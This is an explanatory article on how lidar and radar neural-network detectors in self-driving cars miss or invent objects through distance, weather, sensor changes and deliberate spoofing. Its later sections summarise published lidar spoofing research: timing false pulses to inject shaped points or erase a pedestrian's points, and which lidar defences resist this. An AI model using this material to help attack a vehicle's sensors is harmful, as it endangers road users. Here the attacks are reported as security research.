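# How lidar and radar neural networks in self-driving cars fail, and when sensor fusion fails with them

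## How lidar and radar data become detected objects

Most self-driving cars use cameras, lidar and radar to find the vehicles, people and obstacles around them. Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. Automotive radar measures it with radio waves about four millimetres long, so engineers also call it millimetre-wave radar. Lidar and radar record only the strength, direction and distance of each reflection. A neural network, called the detector, identifies a cluster of reflections as, for example, a parked van. It draws a labelled box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score.

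Detectors err by reporting objects that aren't there (phantom objects) or by failing to report real ones (missed objects). Distance, weather, stray reflections and unfamiliar hardware can cause both errors, and a person can cause them deliberately by sending false signals into a sensor or leaving a misleading object near the road. Carmakers fit several sensors partly in the hope that one will correct another's errors. Whether it does depends heavily on where the error enters the processing between the returning echo and the driving decision.

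### Measuring with light

Most automotive lidars fire a short laser pulse and time its echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the range is R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from a car 50 m ahead arrives after about 334 nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of timing error changes the measured range by 15 cm. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi subsidiary, says lidar has millimetre precision. Taken literally, that figure requires timing echoes to within about seven trillionths of a second.

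The lidar fires each pulse in a known direction, so the range and direction give the position of a point in space. Many thousands of pulses produce a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a sensor reports for one moment. Lidars usually store the brightness of each echo along with the point's position.

A point cloud is much sparser than pictures of one suggest. A roof-mounted lidar might plausibly have neighbouring beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 50 m, those beams land 17 cm apart horizontally and 35 cm apart vertically, so the back of an ordinary car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, returns roughly 40 points. At 100 m it returns about ten. The back of the car blocks the beams from reaching the front, so the detector has to infer a bounding box 4.5 m long from points on the back alone.

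### Measuring with radio waves

An automotive radar usually transmits continuously instead of in pulses. Its frequency rises steadily over some tens of microseconds, in a sweep called a chirp, and then the sweep repeats. This design is called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. When an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. It mixes the outgoing and returning signals to produce one that oscillates at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. Echoes from farther objects arrive later, so their beat frequency is higher. The beat frequency is 2BR/(cT), where B is the bandwidth the chirp sweeps, R is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light, and T is the chirp's duration. If the chirp sweeps 1 GHz in 50 microseconds, a car at 50 m produces a beat frequency of about 6.7 MHz, and a car at 100 m produces twice that.

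Two objects at nearly the same distance produce beats with nearly equal frequencies. A radar that measures for a time T can tell them apart only if those frequencies differ by at least about 1/T. Substituting this difference into the formula gives the range resolution, c/(2B), which is 15 cm at 1 GHz of bandwidth. The chirp duration cancels out, so only more bandwidth improves the resolution.

Radar measures speed using the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. A car closing at 10 m/s shifts a 77 GHz signal by only about 5 kHz, too little to measure from a single chirp, so the radar compares successive chirps. Between two chirps 50 microseconds apart, the car moves half a millimetre and the phase of its echo shifts by about a quarter of a cycle. Radar can therefore measure speed directly from one short burst of chirps, which ordinary pulsed lidar cannot do. However, it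 measures only motion towards or away from the radar, so a cyclist crossing at right angles shows almost no Doppler shift while passing directly in front.

Radar is weak at measuring angle. It finds an echo's direction by comparing the signals at several receiving antennas set side by side. An echo from the left reaches the left-hand antenna slightly earlier, which produces a phase difference of 2πd sin θ/λ between two antennas a distance d apart, where θ is the angle from straight ahead and λ is the wavelength. The smallest angle between two objects that the radar can separate depends on the width of the whole row in wavelengths. For N antennas at the usual spacing of half a wavelength, that angle is about 2/N radians. Eight antennas give 14 degrees, which at 50 m spans 12 m, more than three traffic lanes. Reaching one degree takes around 115 antennas. Designers get part of the way by adding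 transmitters, since each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver can act as one more antenna. Manufacturers sell the densest designs as imaging radar. Lidar largely avoids this problem because its wavelength is thousands of times shorter, so a small lens can form a very narrow beam.

### From point cloud to boxes

Neural networks for images take a regular grid as input, but a point cloud is an unordered list, and most of the space it covers is empty. Lidar detectors therefore usually begin by sorting the points into cells. VoxelNet, which Yin Zhou and Oncel Tuzel of Apple published in 2017, used small 3D boxes called voxels. PointPillars, which Alex Lang and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy published a year later, used columns called pillars that run the full height of the scene. PointPillars became a standard test subject for research on lidar failures, and its steps are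 simple enough to follow using a single car as an example.

The pillars in its standard set-up are 16 cm on a side. The 40 points from the back of the car at 50 m fall into about eleven pillars, three or four points to each. The software describes each point by its position, its brightness, and its offset from the centre of the pillar and from the average position of the other points there. A small network then reduces each pillar's contents to a list of 64 numbers. These lists, arranged on the ground grid, form something like an image seen from above, with 64 channels instead of a photograph's three.

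From there the method resembles image recognition. Convolutional layers, which combine each cell with its neighbours, turn the grid into a feature map, where a cell might represent something like "vertical surface, about as wide as a car, empty space behind". At each place on the map, the last layers compare a few standard box shapes with these features. For each shape, they output a confidence score for every class of object and corrections to the box's position, size and heading. The software drops every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold, and where two remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the higher score. The final output for a detected car is its class, position, dimensions, heading and score.

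The network learns to recognize vehicles entirely from recordings in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Its designers don't specify how many points, or what arrangement of them, make up a vehicle.

### From radar echo to boxes

Radar data needs more processing than lidar data before it yields points. The main tool is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. One transform, within a single chirp, separates the beat frequencies and therefore the distances. A second, across successive chirps, separates speeds, and a third, across the antennas, separates directions. The output is a grid of echo strengths by distance, speed and direction. Reducing the grid to distance and horizontal angle gives a range-azimuth map, on which a car appears as a bright smear.

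*RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) describes each frame of K-Radar, a Korean dataset that many radar studies use, as a grid of 256 distances, 107 horizontal angles, 64 speeds and 37 vertical angles, or about 65 million cells. The grid reaches out to 118 m and spans 107 degrees horizontally, so each cell is 46 cm deep at any distance, but its width grows from 87 cm at 50 m to 1.7 m at 100 m. The back of a car 50 m away is about two cells wide. The radar's actual resolution is coarser than the cell size, because the echo from a single reflecting point spreads over neighbouring cells in a pattern that depends on the antennas and the processing.

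The traditional next step is to discard nearly all of the grid. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) filter sets a threshold for each cell. It averages the strength of the surrounding cells, skipping the closest ones because the object's own echo spills into them, and multiplies the average by a fixed factor. A cell that exceeds its threshold becomes a point. In the textbook version, which averages N cells of random noise and tolerates a false alarm probability P, the factor is N(P^(−1/N) − 1). For 32 cells and one false alarm in a million, a cell has to be about 17 times as strong as the average of its surroundings. The threshold is this strict because, in a grid the size of K-Radar's, even one false alarm in a million produces about 65 points of pure noise per frame. But a faint pedestrian beside a strongly reflecting truck may never exceed it. Leitgeb and colleagues point out that the filter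 leaves very few points per object, and fewest for pedestrians and cyclists.

A detector can then treat the surviving points much like a sparse lidar cloud. Leitgeb and colleagues instead skip the filter and apply a network to the map itself. For every cell of the range-azimuth map, they keep the strongest return at each of the 64 speeds and at each of the 37 vertical angles, 101 numbers in all, which cuts a frame from 260 to 21 megabytes. Their network turns this into a feature map with 128 channels and then into a confidence map for each class of object. Where the confidence exceeds a threshold, the network places the centre of a box and predicts eight numbers: three small corrections to the box's position, three for its length, width and height, and two that encode its heading. The same overlap filter as in lidar then removes duplicates.

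Later stages cannot recover anything that CFAR discards. A network that takes the whole radar map as input receives the faint echoes, but also the clutter, ghost reflections and interference that CFAR would have removed.

### Counting the errors

To score a detector, researchers usually judge each predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Even small position errors can lower the score substantially. Seen from above, a box 4.5 m by 1.8 m that is half a metre too far forward has an IoU of 0.8 with the true box, but if it is half a metre too far to one side, the IoU is only 0.57. Cars are commonly required to reach 0.7, so the box shifted sideways counts as both a false detection and a missed car.

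Once boxes have been matched to objects, precision is the share of reported boxes that correspond to real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that received a box. Phantom detections lower precision, and missed objects lower recall. Raising the confidence threshold generally raises precision but lowers recall, so researchers compute both at every threshold, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, called the average precision. Averaging this over all object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers report it as a percentage.

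A mAP can hide large differences between classes. The radar network of Leitgeb and colleagues reached a mAP of 0.26 on K-Radar, averaged from 0.57 for cars, 0.41 for buses and trucks, 0.05 for pedestrians and 0.01 for bicycles. Pedestrians and bicycles return little radar energy, the smeared echoes of larger objects hide them, and the dataset contains few of them. The score also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. A version trained only on cars scored 0.64 at an IoU threshold of 0.3 and 0.39 at 0.5, with the same predicted boxes. These results cover only a corridor reaching 72 m ahead and 6.4 m to either side.

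mAP also doesn't measure danger. Missing a pedestrian at 8 m lowers the score as much as missing one at 60 m. A missed object can lead to a collision because the car may plan a path through space it wrongly treats as free. A phantom object in the lane can make the car brake hard or swerve unnecessarily, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicle sensors, gives a worked example in which false lidar points form a vehicle ahead and the attacked car brakes. Raising the detector's confidence threshold filters out more phantoms but also makes misses more likely.

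Researchers train and score lidar detectors mostly on three public datasets. KITTI, released in 2012 by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, contains daytime drives around Karlsruhe recorded with a 64-beam lidar. nuScenes, released by nuTonomy in 2019, has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. The Waymo Open Dataset, also from 2019, has 1,150 20-second scenes recorded with five lidars and five cameras, but its original perception data has no radar. Scores on one dataset can't be compared directly with scores on another. KITTI and Waymo match boxes by IoU, while nuScenes requires only that their centres be close enough together, so the sideways-shifted car above would count as a match in nuScenes. Comparison is even harder for radar, where Leitgeb and colleagues call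 direct comparison of models across datasets almost impossible.

### What happens to the boxes, and which cars produce them

In the standard design that Zhang and colleagues describe, the results of perception go to prediction, which estimates where each road user will go. Planning then chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Tracking links each object's boxes from frame to frame and estimates the object's motion. Sensor fusion combines information from lidar, radar and cameras by merging finished boxes, blending the networks' intermediate features, or using one sensor's data to select where to examine the others'.

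Production systems don't have to keep these steps as separate as research code does. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip that extracts information from the raw lidar, radar and camera streams and passes it to fusion networks. The chip runs models ranging from transformers to sparse convolutions, which skip empty cells and suit point clouds well.

Operators of driverless taxis disagree about whether a car needs lidar and radar. Waymo uses both. Its fifth-generation system, on the Jaguar I-PACE, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views out to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). It now drives the Ojai, a vehicle from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and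 stay ahead of Tesla* reports that the Ojai is rolling out in Texas and California. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard engineering, called the combination of lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025).

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes a similar choice. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes identical sensor pods at the vehicle's four corners, each with a 270-degree view, so that at least two pods cover every spot around it. According to The Robot Report, the vehicle also has longwave infrared cameras, which register heat, alongside its lidar, radar and ordinary cameras.

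Tesla has instead removed sensors. Its driver-assistance system once combined eight cameras with a forward radar and several ultrasonic sensors, but the company began to drop the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors a year later, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022). The Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, has eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Lidar and radar errors cannot affect such a car, but it also cannot use those sensors to check its cameras. In Texas, at least, the two approaches have similar numbers of registered vehicles, though not all of these are necessarily carrying riders. The state's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos in mid-November 2026, by the count in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Two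 thirds of the Waymos were still I-PACEs.

In cars that people buy, the software mostly assists a driver who remains responsible. Tesla's software for these cars also relies on cameras, which the Cybertruck manual, *About Self-Driving*, lists as the sensors for its self-driving features. When Tesla gave up radar, other manufacturers' hands-free systems generally used both radar and cameras. Manufacturers have since begun to add lidar, and Waymo (2026) says its own lidar costs have fallen partly because the sensor has spread to consumer vehicles.

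## Lidar network errors from distance, weather and unfamiliar sensors

Lidar detectors make many errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. Many occur because distant objects return very few points.

### Distance

A lidar's beams spread apart as they travel, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. With the same beam spacing as before, the back of the example car returns about 275 points at 20 m and about 17 at 80 m.

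In PointPillars, the back of this car covers about eleven pillars at any distance. At 20 m the beams land 7 cm apart, and each pillar receives about 25 points. At 80 m they land 28 cm apart, which leaves nearly half of the pillars empty and puts two or three points in each of the others. The average position in each pillar is then computed from too few points to carry much information about a surface. The features begin to resemble those of a bush or a signpost, and the confidence score tends to fall. The network can therefore leave a car out of its output even though the lidar has hit it 17 times, because the score is below the threshold.

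In *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023), half of the objects the detector missed completely had fewer than five lidar points, and 90% had fewer than 24. This detector works offline and tracks objects forwards and backwards through a recording. Software in a moving car can't use future frames, so it probably misses more. *CLOCs-R* (2026) notes that SECOND, a widely used voxel detector, also misses many distant cars with fewer than ten points.

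Sparse data can also make a network detect vehicles that aren't there. In *SEIP* (2023), a simulation study of roadside lidars, these false vehicles appeared mainly at the edge of the sensors' range, where the few points in a pillar (a vertical column of space) are more likely to be noise than reflections from a real vehicle.

At 200 m the example car would return about three points. Lidars built for long range return more, but still few. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on a lidar that uses chirps, as radar does, to measure each point's speed towards or away from the sensor. Labelled objects between 200 and 400 m away had 13 to 15 points on average. Using one sweep and no speed data, the detectors reached an average precision of 0.31 to 0.50 for moving vehicles and 0.00 for moving pedestrians. Adding the speeds raised the vehicle scores to between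 0.63 and 0.72, and the best detector's pedestrian score to 0.42. Most of the authors work for Aeva, which makes the lidar, but the comparison changed only the speed input.

The usual remedy for sparse points is to stack several sweeps. With five sweeps and no speed data, the vehicle scores rose to between 0.52 and 0.62. But collecting five sweeps takes half a second, and a car at 60 mph travels 13 m in that time.

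Some misses at long range also result from how the detector was trained. *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization* (2023) changed the density of training point clouds at different ranges. The retrained detectors found some distant objects that they had previously missed, so those objects evidently had enough points to be detected.

### Fog, rain, spray and snow

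Fog weakens a laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so an echo from range R keeps a fraction exp(−2αR) of its clear-air strength, where α is larger in denser fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, uses fog with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 m. It defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. If fog dims laser light as much as visible light, the echo from a car 50 m away falls to about a sixth of its clear-air strength in the lightest of these fogs, a twentieth in the middle one and a four-hundredth in the densest.

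Fog droplets also reflect light back to the sensor, most strongly when they are close to it. A typical lidar reports only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. If an echo from the fog displaces one from a car, the detector receives a false point in the air in front of the car instead of a true point on it.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens, using an experimental lidar that stores the whole returning signal. They parked vehicles 10 to 20 m away and released fog from a stage fog machine in front of them. In the hardest recordings, where the objects' echoes kept less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at objects. A lidar that reported two echoes would have kept 25.5%. The team hasn't yet published detector scores on this data, but losing two thirds of the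 points on a car at 15 m leaves about as many as it would have at 26 m in clear air, which alone wouldn't hide it. The same loss could hide a car at 60 m, where the fog would also weaken the echo across four times the distance. Fog therefore tends to cause missed objects, though the false points near the sensor can also form phantom objects.

Rain generally affects lidar detection less. A wet road reflects much of the light away from the sensor, so the lidar loses more points from the road surface than from vehicles. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) examined missed pedestrians in nuScenes, where the bad weather is mostly rain, and found that weather had little effect on lidar detectors.

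Road spray is a more serious problem. Tyres throw water into a cloud behind the vehicle, and *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) attributes the amount mainly to the vehicle's speed and the depth of water on the road. In the real driving tests of *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), the lidar detector reported phantom objects inside the spray, more often at higher speeds. It also missed the vehicle creating the spray when the cloud blocked one of the lidars. These findings were qualitative, with no error rates. The phantom objects may be more dangerous than the missed vehicles. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) warns that a detector on a highway could mistake spray for an oncoming vehicle, and the car might swerve to avoid it.

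The best measurements in real weather are for snow. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) paired each snowy drive in the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, with a clear-weather drive by the same vehicle. Most pairs follow the same road, though 21 of the 74 snowy drives had no close match. A detector trained on the clear drives scored an average precision of 73.5 out of 100 for cars in clear weather and 64.2 in snow. The same detector trained on snowy drives scored 67.4 in snow. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow destroys some information, which training cannot restore, and also makes cars look different from those in clear-weather recordings, which training can partly correct. More data also helped, even without snow in it. When they added clear-weather frames that had been labelled automatically, the clear-trained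 detector's score in snow rose to 67.9, slightly above that of the snow-trained detector.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that five lidar detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI data unexpectedly became more accurate as snowfall increased. They tested the detectors on recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula in which snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points. Accuracy also rose with snowfall in the CADC dataset, after retraining for that dataset's lidar.

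Filtering out the falling snowflakes raised average precision on the Michigan data by 6.7% on average, and most of the false detections there were boxes drawn on background clutter. But cars in the snowier frames returned more points (a correlation of 0.82), probably because of the snow lying on them. When a pulse hits at an angle, glossy paint reflects it away from the lidar, while snow scatters it in all directions, including back. Settled snow also makes the car slightly bigger. Yang and Bos present this explanation partly as a hypothesis, but they also cite their own controlled study, in which snow-covered cars returned more points and stronger echoes than clean ones. The two snow studies are compatible, since Tang and colleagues compared snow with clear weather, while Yang and Bos compared heavier snow with lighter. Falling snow can thus cause both false detections and misses, while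 settled snow can prevent cars from being missed, though nobody has yet shown the same for pedestrians.

### Surfaces, dirt and movement

Dark paint absorbs much of the near-infrared light that lidars use, and polished surfaces deflect it. Either way, a car returns fewer points and is easier to miss. Mirror-like surfaces can also create phantom objects. If a glass façade deflects a pulse onto a parked van and the echo returns by the same route, the lidar places the van behind the glass, because it calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

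Road signs and number plates have a coating that sends light straight back to its source, and the echo can be strong enough to spill into neighbouring receivers inside the lidar. The point cloud then contains a halo of false points around the sign, an effect called blooming. The halo can make an object look larger, appear as a phantom object, or hide a weaker echo from something beside the sign. Narasimhan and colleagues show scenes in which their chirp-based lidar has no blooming, but don't measure how this affects detection.

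Dust and insects on the sensor's window can block whole beams until someone cleans it. This matters little for nearby objects, but at 80 m, where the example beams are 56 cm apart vertically, only two or three rows of points land on the back of a car. Losing one row removes a third or more of those points, so lost beams mainly cause missed objects.

Movement makes lidar networks misplace objects more than overlook them. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 ms to complete a sweep, and a car driving at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. The software can correct for the movement of the lidar's own vehicle, which it measures, but not for the movement of a car it hasn't detected yet. Combining five sweeps to get more points stretches the moving car into a trail 12 m longer than the car. If the network's predicted box is far enough out of place, it counts as both a false detection and a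 missed car.

### Unfamiliar sensors and places

A detector can also fail in clear weather when its surroundings or its lidar differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference domain shift. *3DLabelProp* (2025) distinguishes changes in the sensor, in the appearance of objects (German and American trucks, for example) and in the type of scene.

Changing the sensor alters the pattern of points on every object. A 32-beam lidar puts about as many rows of points on a car at 40 m as a 64-beam lidar does at 80 m. Mounting height also changes the pattern, so a beam pointing 2 degrees below the horizontal meets the road 49 m away from a lidar mounted at 1.7 m, but 29 m away from one mounted at 1 m. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares the single roof lidar of nuScenes with buses that carry lidars at their corners, and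 states that moving a detector between such layouts often severely degrades its performance. A robotaxi operator faces the same problem whenever it redesigns its sensors, as Waymo did when it went from five lidars to four.

A detector's score can drop in a new country even when it finds every car. Suppose it has learned that cars measure 4.5 by 1.8 by 1.5 m and now encounters a pickup of 5.3 by 2.0 by 1.8 m. From behind, it cannot measure the pickup's length, so it relies on the size it learned. If it predicts a box of that size entirely inside the true one, the IoU is only 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The pickup then counts as missed, although a planner would still know that something was there.

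In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest measured losses. The PV-RCNN detector, trained on clear German roads in KITTI, scored 6.8 for cars in the Canadian snow of CADC, while a copy trained on CADC scored 47.9. CADC also differs from KITTI in its lidar, which has 32 beams instead of 64, and in its larger cars. In the matched drives of Tang and colleagues, snow alone lowered scores by less than ten points. The two studies used different detectors and scoring rules, so one can't subtract that loss directly from the 41-point gap, but most of the gap probably comes from the lidar and the cars.

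Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that detectors memorize the shapes and point densities typical of their training data. Their evidence comes from deliberate attacks, but memorization would explain errors under domain shift equally well. Retraining on data from the new sensor helps, as the CADC scores show, but it requires collecting and labeling that data first.

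### Tests with simulated corruption

Real bad weather is hard to record in quantity, and no two drives are identical. Many researchers therefore use software to add the effects of bad weather to recordings made in clear conditions, which keeps everything else in the scene the same.

The best-known test of this kind for lidar alone is Kong, Liu and colleagues' *Robo3D* (2023). It applies eight corruptions, each at three levels of severity, to KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. The corruptions are fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, lost beams, interference from other lidars, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a change of sensor. Kong and colleagues tested 34 networks, some that draw boxes and others that label individual points. Their main measure adds up a detector's shortfall from a perfect score across the three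 severities and divides it by the same sum for a baseline detector, CenterPoint. By this measure, PointPillars had 11% more error than CenterPoint on KITTI, 3% more on nuScenes and 28% more on Waymo. The measure is good for ranking detectors but does not show how much accuracy each one lost, because the baseline deteriorates too.

On nuScenes, the detectors that scored highest on clean data lost a larger share of their accuracy when the data was corrupted. Detectors trained on 64-beam data also lost more accuracy from snow and motion blur than those trained on the sparser nuScenes point clouds. But some of the corruptions are crude. *Robo3D* simulates motion blur by shifting every point at random, whereas real movement shifts all of a car's points in the same direction. It also applies only one corruption at a time, while spray, snow and a dirty sensor may occur together on a real winter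 road.

Researchers still use its corrupted datasets. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests point-labelling networks on two of them. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives absolute scores for detectors on frames that each had one of six corruptions, at the fourth of five severity levels. On KITTI cars, PointRCNN scored 61.0 and SECOND 62.2, and the study's own training method raised these to 64.4 and 67.1. SECOND scores 73.7 on KITTI's clean test frames, according to *CLOCs-R*, though these are probably not the same frames.

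It is doubtful that such scores predict performance in real weather well. Ikeda and colleagues point out that the usual fog simulations assume the same fog along every beam, whereas real fog is patchy and can hide one part of a car but not another. Tang and colleagues, like Yang and Bos, note that snow simulations add flakes to the air but leave out the snow that settles on cars. In these simulations, accuracy typically falls steadily as snowfall increases, but Yang and Bos found the reverse on real roads. Removing snow from recordings with software is no more reliable. Detectors that Tang and colleagues trained on artificially cleaned snow recordings scored 66.8 and 68.8 in clear weather, well below the 73.5 of the detector trained on real clear drives.

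Even the ranking of detectors may not carry over from simulated to real snow. In *Robo3D*'s simulated snow, a version of the detector Part-A2 that doesn't use standard box shapes had the least error of the seven detectors tested on KITTI, ahead of SECOND. Yang and Bos found that in real snow, a variant of SECOND beat the other detectors they tested, including Part-A2.

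## How outside signals add or erase lidar points

A person can also deliberately corrupt a point cloud by spoofing the lidar, which means sending it signals that make it record false data. Spoofing can add points where there is no object (injection) or erase a real object's points (removal). Both corrupt the point cloud before the neural network processes it.

### Why a false pulse becomes a false distance

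A basic pulsed lidar accepts any pulse at its own wavelength as an echo, even one from another laser. If an outside pulse arrives a time t after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point in the direction it is measuring, at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. For example, a pulse arriving 67 nanoseconds after firing produces a point 10 m away.

An outside pulse can easily be stronger than a true echo. Objects scatter the lidar's light in all directions, so very little returns. If a wall 40 m away reflects half the light that hits it, a receiver lens 5 cm across collects about one five-millionth of the pulse. A beam aimed straight at the lidar loses far less light on the way.

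The attacker can choose how far away a false point appears by timing the signal, but the lidar's scan determines the point's direction. Because the receiver also picks up some light from the side, one source can affect a wide sector. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, altered points across more than 80 degrees of the scan from a single position.

The first published attack, in 2015, relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it. The attacker's device can't relay a pulse before receiving it, so the false point always appears farther away than the device. To place a point nearer, the attacker must send a pulse before the lidar's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when and in which direction the lidar will fire. Older lidars fire in a fixed pattern, which makes this prediction possible. Researchers could inject about ten points this way in 2017 and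 about 200 by 2020. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) injected up to 4,200 and could form them into chosen shapes. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, in the shapes of a car and a person. For comparison, a vehicle close in front normally returns about 2,000 points.

Timing errors limit how accurate such a shape can be, since each nanosecond of error moves a point by 15 cm. On the VLP-16, a 16-beam Velodyne lidar used in most earlier studies, Sato and colleagues found that points within one sweep were about 10 cm out of place (a timing error of about 0.7 nanoseconds) and that the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm between sweeps (about 2.3 nanoseconds).

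Injected points can affect object detection and can also mislead software that locates a vehicle by matching lidar scans, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof*.

### How true points disappear

A lidar reports only the strongest echo or the few strongest echoes of each pulse, so a strong false pulse can displace a true echo, just as an echo from fog can.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, combined this weakness with another. Lidars and driving software discard points very close to the sensor, because measurements there are unreliable and some are reflections from the car's own bodywork. A false return inside this zone displaces the object's echo, and the software then discards the false point too, so the detector receives no point for that beam. The attack also removed points when the lidar reported two echoes per pulse, because the false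 echoes were much stronger than the others.

Cao and colleagues mounted a VLP-16 lidar on a car and drove it towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, with the signal source 5 m ahead and to one side. They removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. With the lidar on a small robot moving at 0.1 m/s, these rates were 95.9% and 85.4%. They attribute the failures to imprecise aiming. These percentages measure how often points were removed, and a detector may still recognize an object from any points that remain.

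Cao and colleagues also found that removal weakened in daylight and with distance, up to the 10 m they tested. Sato and colleagues dispute that these are real limits. They injected more than 6,500 points outdoors in daytime at 10 m, and suspect that the beam in the earlier experiments spread out too much.

### What newer lidars prevent

Sato and colleagues tested three older-generation lidars and six newer ones. The newer models have features that make their pulses harder to imitate, though manufacturers probably added them to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

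One such feature is varied pulse timing, in which the lidar fires at slightly irregular intervals. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds later than an attacker expected, the false point lands 15 m from its intended position. Five of the newer lidars vary their timing. This scattered false points by about a metre on one and by tens of metres on three others.

The sixth, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts a return only if the gap between the pulses matches. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can match it only by chance.

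Both features stopped attackers from adding points in a chosen shape. Of the seven lidars in the main injection tests, attackers could do this only on the VLP-16. It failed on the other older model because that lidar fires two beams at once, so each false pulse entered two receivers and produced two points at the same distance. Attackers could still add random points on the newer lidars. One with varied timing recorded over 19,000, while the XT32 recorded 113.

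Removal still worked on most of the newer lidars because it doesn't require control over where the false points land. Sato and colleagues sent a rapid stream of pulses without trying to predict the lidar's timing. Even when the lidar fired irregularly, some false pulse stronger than the true echo arrived while it was detecting returns, so a random scatter of false points along each beam replaced the true ones. On four lidars, two of them with varied timing, this removed between 72% and 91% of the points in the affected sector. On the XT32 it removed only about 2%. A sixth lidar lost 28 points, but only because the team had no laser at its wavelength, so its protections weren't tested.

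A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it needs more pulses. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so if a lidar sends N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, so the maximum range falls by a factor of about √N. A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach 141 m with two and 100 m with four. Varying the pulse timing barely reduces the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future lidars.

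### Tests at driving speed

In 2025 many of the same researchers moved the experiment to a private test road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the lidar on an approaching car from up to 110 m away and tried to erase the lidar points of a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The car drove at up to 60 km/h. By their count, earlier physical experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 m.

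The researchers tested two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon, which varies its pulse timing, and the Hesai AT128, which fingerprints its pulses. For the AT128, they developed a stronger removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scan. In stationary tests, it removed all of the AT128's points in a sector wide enough to hide a pedestrian, and 96% of the XT32's. The earlier method had removed at most about 20%.

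The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with interference at 60 km/h and in drives without interference.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no interference | Horizon, interference | AT128, no interference | AT128, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
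| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

On the Horizon, removal clearly worked until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, roughly the car's braking distance at 60 km/h. On the AT128, the attack had a large effect beyond 40 m but no measurable effect between 20 and 30 m, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without interference. The AT128 success rates alone therefore overstate the attack's effect. The two lidars were tested with different detectors, so the table can't show which lidar is safer.

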